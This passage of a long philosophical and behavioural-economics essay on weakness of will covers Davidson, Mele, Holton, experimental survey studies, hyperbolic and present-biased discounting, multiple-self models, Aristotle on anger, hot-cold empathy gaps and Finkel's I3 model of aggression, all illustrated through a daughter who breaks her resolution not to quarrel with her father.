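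Davidson thinks this happens in weakness of will. The daughter judges that keeping quiet is better relative to all her reasons, and that answering back is better relative to a few of them, such as the relief it would bring. She then draws her unconditional conclusion from those few reasons and acts on it. P2 concerns only unconditional judgments, while under P3 people act against conditional judgments based on all their reasons, so all three principles can be true.

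The daughter has not contradicted herself, but Davidson considers her irrational because she has violated what he calls the principle of continence, which requires a person to do what they judge best given all the relevant reasons available to them. The relief gives her a reason to answer back, but even by her own standards she has no reason to answer back *rather than* keep quiet.

### When people act against the unconditional conclusion

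Many philosophers think Davidson explained a real phenomenon but not the hardest case. Christine Tappolet's encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* traces the objection to Robert Audi and Bratman, who both published it in 1979. In Bratman's version, a depressed man called Sam is well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

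Unlike Poirot, Sam doesn't seem to be waiting for further considerations, and he says without qualification that abstaining would be best. If he is right about himself, he has reached the unconditional conclusion and is acting against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, Davidson very probably thought this was impossible. On Davidson's later view, intentions are unconditional judgments, so anyone who drinks intentionally has concluded that drinking is better.

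Davidson could reply that Sam is reporting only what all his reasons support. The sentence "it would be best to abstain" fits either kind of judgment, so Sam's saying it doesn't settle which one he has made. But a weakness of this reply is that it allows Davidson to reinterpret any apparent counterexample, and the only evidence that Sam has not drawn the unconditional conclusion is that he is drinking. Hare's claim that people do not really believe what they fail to act on has a similar weakness.

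The American philosopher Alfred Mele allows for Sam's case by separating how highly a person ranks something from how strongly they are drawn to it. In his 1987 book on irrationality, he argues that the strength of a desire can be out of line with how the person evaluates what they desire. For example, a reward that seems close can attract someone far more strongly than they think it deserves. With this distinction, Davidson's principles no longer conflict. If to "want A more" means to rank A higher, P2 is plausible but P1 is not, since people do not always do what they rank highest. The reverse is true if it means to be more strongly drawn to A.

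Mele and Socrates both think nearness matters, but disagree about what it changes. Socrates thinks nearness distorts the daughter's estimate, so that 8 units of misery look like 2. If Mele is right, the daughter can know that she is trading 8 units of misery for 3 of satisfaction and still feel more drawn to the satisfaction.

One objection to Mele's account is that it makes weak people hard to distinguish from people who cannot help what they do. If the daughter's desire to answer back was stronger than any desire to keep quiet, it is unclear in what sense she was free to keep quiet. The philosopher Gary Watson raised this problem in 1977 by asking why a weak person does not resist. If she chose not to, or thought resisting was not worth the effort, she had changed her judgment. If she underestimated the effort required, she made a mistake, which is a different fault from weakness. Watson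 concludes that she was unable to resist. He says she differs from someone with a compulsion because ordinary self-control would have been enough, and she could and should have developed it.

Some everyday evidence counts against this. If the daughter would have stopped shouting as soon as a neighbor rang the doorbell, then she seems to have been able to stop. Watson could answer that the doorbell would have given her a new motive, embarrassment, and that she could not have stopped without one. But it is not obvious that being able to do something requires a motive strong enough to make one do it. People also blame one another for weak-willed acts, which would be hard to justify if nobody could have acted otherwise. Watson can reply that the blame is for failing to develop self-control.

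Another objection is that Mele makes weakness of will too ordinary. If desires vary only in strength, a judgment about what is best may look like one more influence on action, and acting against it may seem no stranger than acting against fashion. Mele himself warns against this. Tappolet attributes to the philosopher Michael Smith the more moderate position that people who judge an act best are either motivated to do it or irrational. Judgment would then have a special role in action without always determining what people do.

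### Giving up a resolution too easily

Holton argued in 1999 that all these philosophers had misidentified weakness of will. He accepted that people can act against their better judgment, but thought that ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean abandoning a *resolution*, an intention formed to withstand contrary desires that the person expects to have. In his view, someone shows weakness of will if they unreasonably give up a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to withstand.

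The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a plan to run five miles the next day. A woman who breaks her leg in the morning and does not run is not weak-willed. But suppose she made the plan on Monday because she knew she would feel sluggish on Tuesday. If she then stays at home because she feels sluggish, Holton would call her weak-willed. Not every broken resolution counts as weakness of will, because some are not worth keeping. For example, a person who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it is like, does better to drink.

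Either failure can occur without the other. A smoker who admits that he ought to quit acts against his judgment with every cigarette, but if he has never resolved to quit, he breaks no resolution. The runner may persuade herself on Tuesday that a day of rest would do her good. If she then skips her run, she follows her judgment at the time, however poor, but still gives up her resolution too easily. If a researcher asked her that evening whether she had done what she thought best, she would sincerely say yes.

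The philosopher Alison McIntyre compares a runner who persuades herself that she need not run with one who stays at home while admitting that she ought to. On the traditional view, only the runner who admits it acts against her judgment, so only she shows the more serious irrationality. McIntyre thinks this is backwards, since it would give people a reason to deceive themselves. In her view, someone who gives in but stays clearheaded about her reasons usually does better than someone who rationalizes.

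Others doubt that the failures are as independent as Holton suggests. In *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, Radoilska (2012) draws on Aristotle to argue that breaking a resolution is a secondary failure. She thinks people make resolutions to deal with an existing tendency toward akrasia, and are weak-willed in Holton's sense when the attempt fails. This fits the daughter well, who made her resolution because earlier visits had ended in quarrels. It is less convincing for someone who resolves to go through with their first parachute jump because they expect to be frightened.

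### What people call weakness of will

Holton had not tested his claim about ordinary usage, and in 2010 Mele tested it on students. When he asked them to define weakness of will, about 15 percent mentioned doing something despite believing or knowing that one should not, and only one student mentioned doing something despite having decided or intended not to. When he asked other students to choose between these descriptions, 49 percent preferred the one about belief, 33 percent the one about decision, and 18 percent neither.

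Mele also gave students a story about Joe, who thinks it would be best to stop smoking on New Year's Eve but cannot bring himself to decide to, and smokes the next morning as usual. Joe acts against his judgment without breaking a resolution to quit, but 80 percent of the students agreed that he "displays some weakness of will". Mele concluded that either acting against one's judgment or breaking a resolution is enough for weakness of will in the ordinary sense.

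Holton and the philosopher Joshua May found problems with this evidence in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton 2010). Joe talks about having to psych himself up to make the decision, so readers may think that he has resolved to *decide* to quit and has broken that resolution. The word "some" also makes the statement easy to accept. And when Mele asked whether Joe "does not display any weakness of will", only 58 percent disagreed, although disagreeing should mean the same as agreeing with the original statement.

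May and Holton therefore ran their own experiments, in which people rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the first, 97 people each read one of four stories:

- Newman, who has been told by his doctor to lose weight, thinks it best to diet and plans to. After two weeks he gives in and eats doughnuts.
- Christabel, a married Victorian woman, thinks it wrong and unwise to have an affair but plans one and goes through with it.
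- Rocky decides to play football although he thinks he should keep a promise to his mother not to. He then loses his nerve and stays away.
- Kima thinks it best to seduce a colleague and does so.

The second experiment, with 274 students, used a single character, Carl, who thinks he should follow his doctor's advice not to go skydiving. The four versions differ in whether he resolves to jump or not to jump, and in what he then does. The table gives the average agreement that Carl displayed weakness of will.

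| What the character acted against | Newman, Christabel, Rocky and Kima | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgment and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgment only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

In both experiments, people were more inclined to see weakness of will when the character acted against a judgment, and also when the character broke a resolution. This counts against Holton's original claim that only resolutions matter. But when the character did only one of these, the average rating was near or below the midpoint of 4, which counts against Mele's claim that one is enough. May and Holton conclude that the ordinary concept has typical cases with several features rather than a strict definition, and that people become less willing to apply the term as these features disappear.

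Carl's scores were lower than those in the first experiment, even when he acted against both his judgment and his resolution. May and Holton suspected that people had been less critical of him because skydiving is morally neutral. To test this, they asked 117 students about Phil, a character who resolves to stay in and read but goes out with his friends. When the friends planned to watch a movie, agreement that Phil showed weakness of will averaged 5.23 if he had meant to read French literature and 4.89 if he had meant to read Nazi texts. When the friends planned to get drunk and pick fights with immigrant children, the averages were 5.73 and 5.52.

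So people were more willing to see weakness in a bad act than in a neutral one, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. This does not fully explain Carl's scores, because Phil's choice of a movie over French literature is also morally neutral, yet it scored 5.23, while Carl's act scored 4.01. Perhaps, as May and Holton also suggest, people found it odd to call someone weak for jumping out of a plane.

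These results come mostly from American students reading short stories, and they concern how people use a phrase, not what causes their behavior. They are still a reason to be careful about what a family member means by the phrase. If the daughter's brother says she was weak on Saturday, he may mean that she broke her resolution or ignored her own judgment, but he may also be expressing disapproval of the shouting.

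### A clear-eyed outburst

*An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (Haas, 2018) lists "clear-eyed" among the names philosophers use for acting against an unconditional judgment. Suppose the daughter's outburst was of this kind. When her father asks about the degree, she judges without reservation that it would be best to let the question pass, but she shouts anyway. On Sunday she tells her partner, "I knew I should stop."

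Socrates would have to say she is mistaken, because shouting must have looked better to her in the moment. The outburst would still be no better a guide to her good than her declaration on Thursday, since she judged more accurately from a distance. Hare would say she either could not stop or did not really think she ought to. If she could have stopped, her partner should infer what she judged best at dinner from what she did.

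Aristotle would be more willing to believe her on Sunday than on Saturday evening. Her words at the table could have been like an actor's lines, but her calm regret indicates that she still holds the principle she stated on Thursday. He would also ask whether she had stopped to think before she shouted. If she had not, a warning before the next visit might help, but if she had, he would expect her to be harder to cure.

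Davidson could accept that she sincerely judged silence best in light of all her reasons, but he would deny that she drew the unconditional conclusion. Her declaration would then summarize her reasons well but not reliably predict what she will do. Mele can accept "I knew I should stop" as literally true. The outburst shows how strongly she wanted to answer back, not how highly she ranked doing so. But if strength and ranking can differ this much, her partner cannot test the declaration by that one evening. Her partner would learn more from seeing whether she will give something up to prevent another quarrel, for instance by paying for a hotel room next time.

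Holton would first ask whether it was reasonable for her to drop the resolution. It might have been if her father had insulted her partner. But he asked the question that had started earlier quarrels, and she had made the resolution to withstand her anger at that question. On Holton's account she was therefore weak-willed, and would have been even if she had convinced herself at the table that her father needed to hear it. If her judgment changed when he provoked her and changed back by morning, that is weak evidence against the judgment she declared on Thursday, unless the calm judgment was mistaken.

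## Preferences that reverse with time, and the idea of several selves

A person's preference can also change without provocation or new information, because one of the options has come closer. In *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, the economist David Laibson (2010) asks his audience whether they would like a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute massage in an hour. He then offers the same choice for a week later. Someone who picks the short massage today and the long one for next week will probably want to change that plan when next week comes, because an hour's wait matters more to them when it starts now. They know all along how long each massage lasts and how long they would have to wait for it, so they may not be making the error of measurement that Socrates would look for.

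### How nearness reverses a preference

To discount a reward is to give it less weight the longer one has to wait for it. Many psychologists describe discounting with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how steeply they discount. If k is 1 per day, a reward of 100 is worth 50 when it is a day away and 25 when it is three days away. Suppose the person can choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes three days later.

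| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 | Larger |
| 5 | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/9 = 11.1 | Larger |
| 2 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 | Tie |
| 1 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 | Smaller |
| 0 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | Smaller |

Ten days before the smaller reward is available, waiting an extra three days for one twice as large raises the denominator from 11 to 14, which matters less than the doubled reward. When the smaller reward is available immediately, the same wait raises the denominator from 1 to 4, which matters more than the doubling. So the person sincerely plans to wait and keeps that preference until two days before the smaller reward, then prefers to take the smaller one.

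Economists traditionally assume exponential discounting, V = A × δ^D, where δ is the share of a reward's value that remains after each day of delay. Someone with δ = 0.9 values the larger reward at 72.9 when the smaller one is at hand, which is 1.46 times the value of the smaller one. The ratio is the same ten days earlier, because the three extra days always multiply the larger reward's value by 0.9³. A less patient person with δ = 0.7 would prefer the smaller reward at every distance. Neither person's preference ever reverses, so impatience alone doesn't make anyone abandon a plan. In *Breakdown of Will*, the American psychiatrist George Ainslie argues from experiments with animals and people, clinical observations and neuroanatomy that real discounting is hyperbolic, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

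A third version is easier to handle mathematically. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ works as before, and β, a number below 1, reduces the weight of everything not immediate. Economists call this extra discount present bias, and a lower β means more of it. Laibson (2018) simplifies by setting β to one half and δ to 1, so anything later counts half as much as it would now, however long the delay.

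With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the person in the example prefers the larger reward on every day before the smaller one arrives, because β halves the value of both. On the day itself, β halves only the value of the larger reward, to 36.5, so the person takes the 50. Laibson's own example is someone who wants to start saving hard next year but, when next year arrives, wants to put it off another year.

### Choosing in advance and again on the day

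To observe such reversals, researchers have to ask the same people about the same dates twice. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger did this in *Working Over Time* (2013), a working paper that a journal published in 2015. They gave students at Berkeley two tedious jobs, copying rows of blurry Greek letters and completing lines in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In the first week, participants used sliders to divide tasks between the second week and the third, at several rates of exchange. At one rate, each task they did in the second week saved them one and a half tasks in the third, and at another it saved them half a task. In the second week they divided the tasks again, without seeing their earlier answers. A computer then picked one of their decisions from the two weeks, and they had to do the work it called for.

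Participants received $100 at the end of seven weeks if they had completed all the work, so they were choosing only when to do it. They also did some tasks before each set of choices, so they knew both times how tedious the work was.

The 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the second week when they chose in advance, but 24.12 when they chose once that week had come. The corresponding β is .888. For choices between cash now and cash later, β was .974, which indicates almost no present bias. By the researchers' measure, 56 percent of participants were present-biased about work, while 29 percent had the opposite bias and brought work forward. A person's β for work was almost uncorrelated with their β for money (−.05).

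One explanation for the weaker result with money is that people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Someone who takes $20 today may save it, and someone who waits can borrow in the meantime. Their choice of payment date is therefore weak evidence of when they want to spend the money. An hour of copying Greek letters can't be saved or borrowed, so the choice of when to do it is better evidence of people's preferences about timing.

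*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and also found less present bias for money than for other rewards. Its estimate of β is .938 for money, after a correction for selective reporting, and .750 for other rewards. Effort falls between money and rewards that people consume, such as food. The size of the difference is less certain. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), which covers 220 estimates from 28 articles, the difference shrank after a correction for selective reporting. Choices about money can still be useful evidence. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2020) found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families, and the students' choices about money predicted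 their behavior outside the experiment better than their choices about food did.

The present bias in these averages is too weak to explain every broken plan. If β is .75 and other discounting is negligible, present bias reverses a choice only when the later option is better by less than a third. In the earlier example, the daughter accepted 8 units of misery on Sunday for 3 of satisfaction on Saturday. Present bias alone could explain that only if her β were below 3/8, or .375. She may be unusually present-biased, but more likely nearness combined with something else, such as anger.

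### When it is reasonable to change course

Some economists reply that people who want the sooner reward may be responding sensibly to risk. Cash in hand is certain, while a promise of cash next month depends on the experimenter keeping it. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a certain early payment to a later one that had an 80 percent chance of arriving. When the early payment had a 50 percent chance of arriving and the later one 40 percent, people seemed more patient, although the later payment was again 80 percent as likely as the early one. So people may choose the sooner reward partly because it is certain, and an experimenter could mistake that for present bias.

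Uncertainty can even produce the hyperbolic formula exactly. Suppose a promised reward may fall through at any moment, at a constant rate that the person does not know. If their beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, they will put the chance that the promise survives D days at 1/(1 + kD). A person who feels no impatience, and only multiplies each reward by the chance of getting it, would then produce every number in the table. They would plan to wait for the 100 when both rewards were far off, but take the 50 if someone they had never dealt with offered it on the spot.

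But this person would not go back on a plan. If both promises have held for ten days, that is evidence that they are reliable. When the 50 arrives, the chance that the 100 will survive three more days is 11/14, so the 100 is worth about 79. Such uncertainty can justify giving different answers to two questions on the same day, but not reversing a choice between the same two dates, which is what the participants in the Greek and Tetris experiment did.

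They might still have had good reasons, since people learn things as time passes. A student may wake up ill on the day of the work or find that a friend is in town. But if people foresee their circumstances accurately on average, the surprises that lead them to do more work now should roughly cancel out those that lead them to do less. The shifts didn't cancel out, which suggests present bias or a regular error in forecasting. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, the economist Matthew Gibson and his coauthors separated the two by giving people information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause of reversals and were consistent with optimism. A reminder of how the last few weeks went would help an optimist who always expects more free time next week more than advice about willpower would.

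The risk that a choice won't take effect can also hide present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers choose how to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. In the Greek and Tetris experiment, each choice participants made on the day had only a 9 percent chance of counting, so that study may have understated present bias.

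### Binding oneself in advance

People who expect their preferences to reverse can use a commitment device, which removes or penalizes an option they expect to want later. Laibson argues that assets such as pensions and houses serve as commitment devices, whatever else people want them for, because their owners cannot easily turn them into cash. At the end of 1994, such assets made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion that American households held. A clearer case is the Christmas club, a savings scheme in which people put money aside for December. For many years these clubs paid no interest, so their only advantage over an ordinary savings account was that the money was harder to withdraw.

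In the fourth week, when a second round of choices began, Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a commitment device that would make their advance choices much more likely to count than the ones they made on the day. When the device was free, 59 percent accepted it. In the first round, these people had put off an average of 3.58 tasks when the day came, against 0.89 for the others. This is hard to explain if people had changed their choices only because they had learned something useful, since they would then want to stay flexible. But when the device cost 25 cents, 91 percent turned it down. Optimism would explain this, because people who expect to keep to their plans see no point in paying for help. Or the device may have been worth very little, because it protected only a few minutes of work.

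The economist Robert Strotz argued in the 1950s that it can be rational to bind oneself against a foreseen change of taste. Doing so favors the earlier preference over the later one, and Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler, in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), question whether that is always right. They imagine a man who at three in the afternoon would rather have fish for dinner, and at dinnertime would rather have meat. If he shops at three and knows this about himself, it is not obvious that he should buy fish. By contrast, another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good. It makes sense for him to phone in his order at three, because he himself regards what he wants at the table as a mistake. A preference is not better simply because it came first or because the person held it calmly.

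### Successive selves, planners and subagents

The conflict between the man at three o'clock and the man at dinner resembles a conflict between two people, and several theorists have modeled it that way. Strotz called a person over time "an infinity of individuals". Laibson treats a consumer as a series of selves, each of whom controls spending for one period and tries to influence the next. In his model, the selves agree on trade-offs between future periods, such as next June and next July, but each gives extra weight to its own present. If the daughter listed her values on Thursday, the list would record Thursday's preferences, but her other selves could endorse most of what it said about the distant future.

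Ainslie thinks these successive selves bargain with each other. He argues in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (Ainslie, 2012) that people predict their own behavior from their current choices, so they come to treat each choice as a precedent. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up every week, and the person considers it one day before the first smaller reward. In that week's choice alone, the smaller reward is worth 25 and the larger one 20, so the person prefers the smaller. But if the person believes that giving in once means giving in every time, the choice is between two series of rewards. Over four weeks the smaller rewards are worth 35.9 and the larger ones 37.4, so the person now prefers to wait. The bargain is binding without outside enforcement because someone who gives in loses the expectation of holding out later.

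The example also shows why Ainslie finds the beta-delta version inadequate for explaining self-control. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, taking the 50 on the day is worth 13.6 more than waiting, while the advantages of waiting in all future weeks add up to only 10.5. Under the hyperbolic formula, distant rewards lose their value so slowly that enough future weeks will outweigh any immediate advantage.

A bargain of this kind depends on what the person counts as breaking it. The daughter might tell herself that a quarrel doesn't count if her father started it, and she could then shout without expecting to shout on the next visit. The philosopher Jeanne Peijnenburg, in *Shaping your past selves*, adds that an action can change how past behavior counts as well as set a precedent. A prompt apology, for instance, might make Saturday's quarrel an exception instead of one more in a series. Ainslie accepts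 that his theory therefore cannot predict a unique set of preferences from the rewards on offer. If he is right, a list of the daughter's values would record the terms on which her present and future selves currently cooperate. Those terms might be different if she had kept the peace on the last two visits, even with the same rewards.

Shefrin and Thaler add a "planner" to supervise the successive selves. Their model has a "doer" for each period, who controls what the person does then and cares only about satisfaction at that time, and a single planner, who cares about the person's whole life. They compare the planner to the head of an organization whose staff have interests of their own, and expect the planner to use similar methods of control. This explains Christmas clubs, which make no sense in standard theory, where having fewer options can never make a consumer better off. Unlike Strotz,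 they also allow for conflict at a single moment, because the planner and the current doer can want different things, so the daughter at dinner could be shouting while wishing that she would stop.

In this model, a list of the daughter's values would be the planner's. This is appealing because only the planner considers her whole life, but Shefrin and Thaler assume the planner's authority without arguing for it. The planner's only aim is a good balance among the satisfactions of all the doers, including Saturday's. A list that gave no weight to the relief of answering back would therefore misstate what the planner wants.

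Kaj Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019) calls the idea of a person as a single agent who pursues goals based on beliefs a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that works until the details it hides start to matter. It divides the mind further, into many subagents that favor different actions and compete for control of behavior. A subagent may be as simple as a habit of reaching for the phone when bored. Some are "protectors", which form after painful experiences and override ordinary planning when a similar situation seems to be coming. On this view, people fail to do what they think best because only part of the mind has accepted that it is best.

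Perhaps the daughter learned at fourteen that her father stopped criticizing her only when she shouted. Her outburst would then be a way to prevent criticism, but if the part of her that plans weekends listed her values, it would leave that purpose out. Sotala's model gives people a reason to look for such purposes, which can be useful. But it is easy to invent a protector after the fact for almost anything a person does, so the model explains little without independent evidence that the protector exists.

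### The case for an undivided mind

In *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, the philosopher Edmund Henden argues that we can explain weakness of will without positing parts of the mind. He is answering philosophers such as Davidson, who added a divided mind to his account of weakness of will in 1982. Davidson was puzzled by how a desire can make someone act against their better judgment, since the desire causes the act without justifying it. He observed that this is not puzzling when it happens between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you come in to look at it, my wish has caused your visit without being your reason for it. Davidson concluded that something similar happens between the parts of one mind.

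Henden replies that the garden case is intelligible because the wish works indirectly, through the flower. A desire can also work indirectly within one mind. For example, the daughter's wish to answer back could make her disregard her other reasons and so lead her to shout. He also thinks the puzzle depends on an ambiguity in the word "reason". The wish to answer back can be the reason that moved her without being a good enough reason, and this requires only one mind.

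Other philosophers use parts of the mind to explain why people act on the weaker reason. Sebastian Gardner describes lasting clusters of related goals and beliefs, so that the desire for another drink at a party gains strength from a whole cluster devoted to pleasure. Henden grants that such clusters may exist, but objects that if all actions come from one cluster or another, the clusters cannot explain why the pleasure cluster beat the sensible one on this occasion. David Pears goes further and treats the parts as agents that plan and outwit each other. Critics answer that this only moves the problem, since an agent inside the mind could be irrational too and would then need parts of its own.

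Henden offers three ordinary mechanisms instead of parts of the self. A striking feature of an option, such as the calming effect of wine, can strengthen a desire without changing the person's judgment. The nearness of an option can do the same, as Mele also argued. And a smoker who is trying to quit may accept a cigarette to end the discomfort of inner conflict, while seeing that the excuse for accepting it is hollow.

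His objections apply to some models more than others. Shefrin and Thaler say only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences, and Ainslie denies that self-control requires a separate faculty of will or brain centers with incompatible goals. For both, the selves are mainly a way of describing how one person's preferences conflict. The objections apply more strongly to Sotala, who uses subagents to explain why people act as they do. Sotala could answer part of the objection by saying that some subsystems of the brain can be identified separately from the failures they explain, but he would still have to show why one subsystem prevailed on a given evening.

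If Henden is right, the same self made the daughter's declaration and did the shouting, so she cannot attribute the shouting to a doer or a protector. A list of her values would record what she judges worth caring about, even if her desires are sometimes stronger or weaker than that judgment warrants. But Henden also doubts that every reversal shows weakness, because a person whose preference changes as the moment approaches may have changed their mind. If the daughter did, she was not acting against her judgment on Saturday, and a list she wrote on Thursday and a different one she wrote at the table would both have been accurate when she wrote them.

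## How anger changes what a person wants

The daughter was also angry when she gave up a peaceful weekend for a moment's satisfaction. Angry people are nearly always angry about something, and the daughter may have been angry about something she values. Anger can still look like an intrusion, because it can start within seconds and be gone by morning.

### Aristotle's hasty servant

In a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that one edition titles *Lack of self-control with respect to anger is less disgraceful*, Aristotle compares giving in to anger with giving in to appetite. He says anger listens to reason but mishears it, like a servant who runs out before hearing the whole instruction, or a dog that barks at a knock before looking to see whether it is a friend. When reason or imagination tells a person they have been insulted, they conclude that the insult must be fought and boil up at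 once. Appetite involves no such conclusion, because a person only has to be told that something is pleasant to go after it. So Aristotle thinks a person who gives in to anger is in a way giving in to reason, unlike someone who gives in to appetite.

At dinner, the daughter's full thought might have been "He is belittling me, and I have decided to let that pass," but she acted in anger after the first half. Or she may have been more like the dog and mistaken simple curiosity from her father for belittlement.

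In another translation, *Incontinence in anger less blamed than in appetite*, the angry person concludes that whoever gave the insult is an enemy. The difference matters in a family, because the daughter can fight an insult from a man she loves, but it is harder to treat him as an enemy and still want to get along with him.

Aristotle has three further arguments. The first is that people more readily pardon impulses that are natural and common, and anger is more natural than a craving for unnecessary pleasures. His example is a man who excuses striking his father by saying that his father struck his grandfather, and that his own little boy will one day strike him, because it runs in the family. The second is that angry people act openly, while people driven by appetite scheme. The third is that people feel pain when they act in anger, whereas those who commit wanton aggression enjoy it.

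The argument about mishearing is the most convincing, because anger usually depends on a belief. If the daughter learned that her father had asked only because a neighbor had just gone back to college, she would probably calm down, but no explanation of why the wine is on the table would make her want it less. Appetites can come with reasons too, though, as when someone decides they deserve dessert after a hard week. Aristotle is also comparing how disgraceful the two failures are, not how much damage they do, and a servant who rushes off after hearing half an instruction can cause more trouble than one who ignores it.

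The family habit explains why the man struck his father, but it doesn't excuse him. If being common in a family made an act pardonable, the families with the worst habits would be the least to blame. Aristotle adds a second story, about a man whose son was dragging him out of the house. The man told his son to stop at the doorway, because he had dragged his own father only that far. This family kept to a limit even when angry, which suggests that its members had more control than they admitted.

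The other two arguments are weaker. Anger can last and turn into a plan to embarrass someone in front of guests. People also sometimes enjoy telling someone off, and Aristotle himself says in the *Rhetoric* that the prospect of revenge makes anger partly pleasant.

### Why calm people misjudge their angry selves

A hot state is a condition such as anger, hunger or arousal that temporarily changes what a person wants. George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, made such states a subject of research in economics. Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022) introduces his work with the idea that people find it almost as hard to predict how they themselves would act in other circumstances as to imagine being in someone else's position.

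In Loewenstein's account, a hot state gives more weight to the goals connected with it and narrows attention to those goals and to the present. A hungry person cares more about food, and an angry person cares more about hitting back. He adds that calm people underestimate both effects, an error psychologists call the cold-to-hot empathy gap.

Socrates would say that the daughter underestimated Sunday's 8 units of misery. On Loewenstein's account, Saturday's 3 units of satisfaction may have actually risen to 9, because retaliating is worth more to an angry person than to a calm one. She could have measured the satisfaction correctly and still failed to consider Sunday's misery, because her attention had narrowed to the man across the table.

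Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring the cold-to-hot empathy gap in smokers*, tested the third part of the account on craving. They asked smokers, some of whom were craving a cigarette, to predict how much they would value smoking in a later session, when they would all be craving. Only the smokers who were not craving when they made the prediction underestimated this value. The design is persuasive because it compares people's forecasts with what they wanted when the time came.

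Evidence about anger is less direct. In three experiments, people overestimated how willing they would be to give an embarrassing public performance for money when the performance was hypothetical or some way off. People who were first made afraid or angry were less willing to sign up. This fits the idea that calm people leave emotion out of their forecasts. But one might expect anger to make people bolder, so it probably worked here by reminding them what an unpleasant emotion feels like. The experiments did not test whether people can predict what they will do when angry. Testing that would require asking calm people how they would respond to an insult, insulting them on another day, and comparing their responses with their predictions.

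If the gap extends to anger, the daughter could have accurately described on Thursday what she cared about and still predicted her own behavior poorly. But Sheeran and Webb describe evidence that optimistic goals can make people try harder and do better overall. So her overconfidence may have helped on Friday, even if it left her unprepared on Saturday.

The same error can distort memory. By Sunday morning the daughter can no longer feel how much the question stung, so she may conclude that it was trivial and that she simply behaved badly.

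### Provocation, urge and restraint

Loewenstein's account does not explain why the same question starts a quarrel on one evening and not on another. The American psychologist Eli Finkel has a model for this. *The I3 Model* (Finkel and Hall, 2017) introduces it with an incident from 1947, when the writer Arthur Koestler threw a glass at Jean-Paul Sartre's head after hours of drinking and arguing about politics. As far as anyone can tell, Koestler was provoked by Sartre's attempt to seduce Koestler's wife at the table.

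The model divides the causes of an aggressive act into three groups:

- *Instigation* is the provocation, such as Sartre's attempt at seduction. It would give most people in that setting some urge to retaliate.
- *Impellance* covers whatever makes this person's urge stronger on this occasion, such as a quick temper or hours of irritating debate.
- *Inhibition* covers whatever helps the person to hold back, such as self-control or commitment to the relationship. Alcohol weakens it.

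Finkel's "perfect storm" theory adds a prediction. Aggression is especially likely when provocation and impellance are strong and inhibition is weak.

Some invented numbers show how this could work for the daughter. Suppose her urge to shout is the strength of the provocation multiplied by her impellance, and she shouts if the urge is greater than her restraint. Her father's question always has a strength of 2. On Friday she is rested and cheerful, with an impellance of 1 and a restraint of 5, so her urge is only 2 and she keeps quiet. By Saturday, a day of small criticisms has doubled her impellance, which raises the urge to 4. Wine has also lowered her restraint to 3, so she shouts. If either the criticisms or the wine had been absent, she would have kept quiet.

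The evidence comes mainly from romantic couples. *Self-Regulatory Failure and Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration* (Finkel, DeWall and colleagues, 2009) reports that participants were far more likely to feel a violent impulse during a conflict than to act on one. So people usually restrain the impulse, and an observer who sees only the outbursts will miss the many provocations that people let pass.

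A 35-day diary study tested all three parts together. At the start, participants rated their tendency to get even with their partner. Each day they reported how provoking the partner had been and how committed they felt, and chose how many pins to stick into a doll that stood for the partner. Participants used the most pins when they were vengeful, had been strongly provoked and felt little commitment that day. But the typical participant on a typical day used none, and sticking pins into a doll has fewer consequences than shouting at someone. In another experiment, participants believed they were exchanging electric shocks with an opponent, who did not exist. Those with aggressive tendencies who had taken a placebo responded to strong shocks with especially strong ones. A 40-milligram dose of paroxetine, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, reduced this response.

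Finkel and Hall admit that such results do not show whether commitment helps people restrain an urge or keeps the urge from arising. They also treat the model as a framework of assumptions, and say that only theories derived from it, such as the perfect storm, can turn out false. *Illicit drug use and male barroom aggression*, a study of Australian construction workers, describes the support for the model as partial and the model as more theoretical than empirical so far. Its three categories are so broad that any cause can easily be fitted into one of them after the event. The daughter can best use the model as a list of things to change before the next visit.

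### Does restraint run out?

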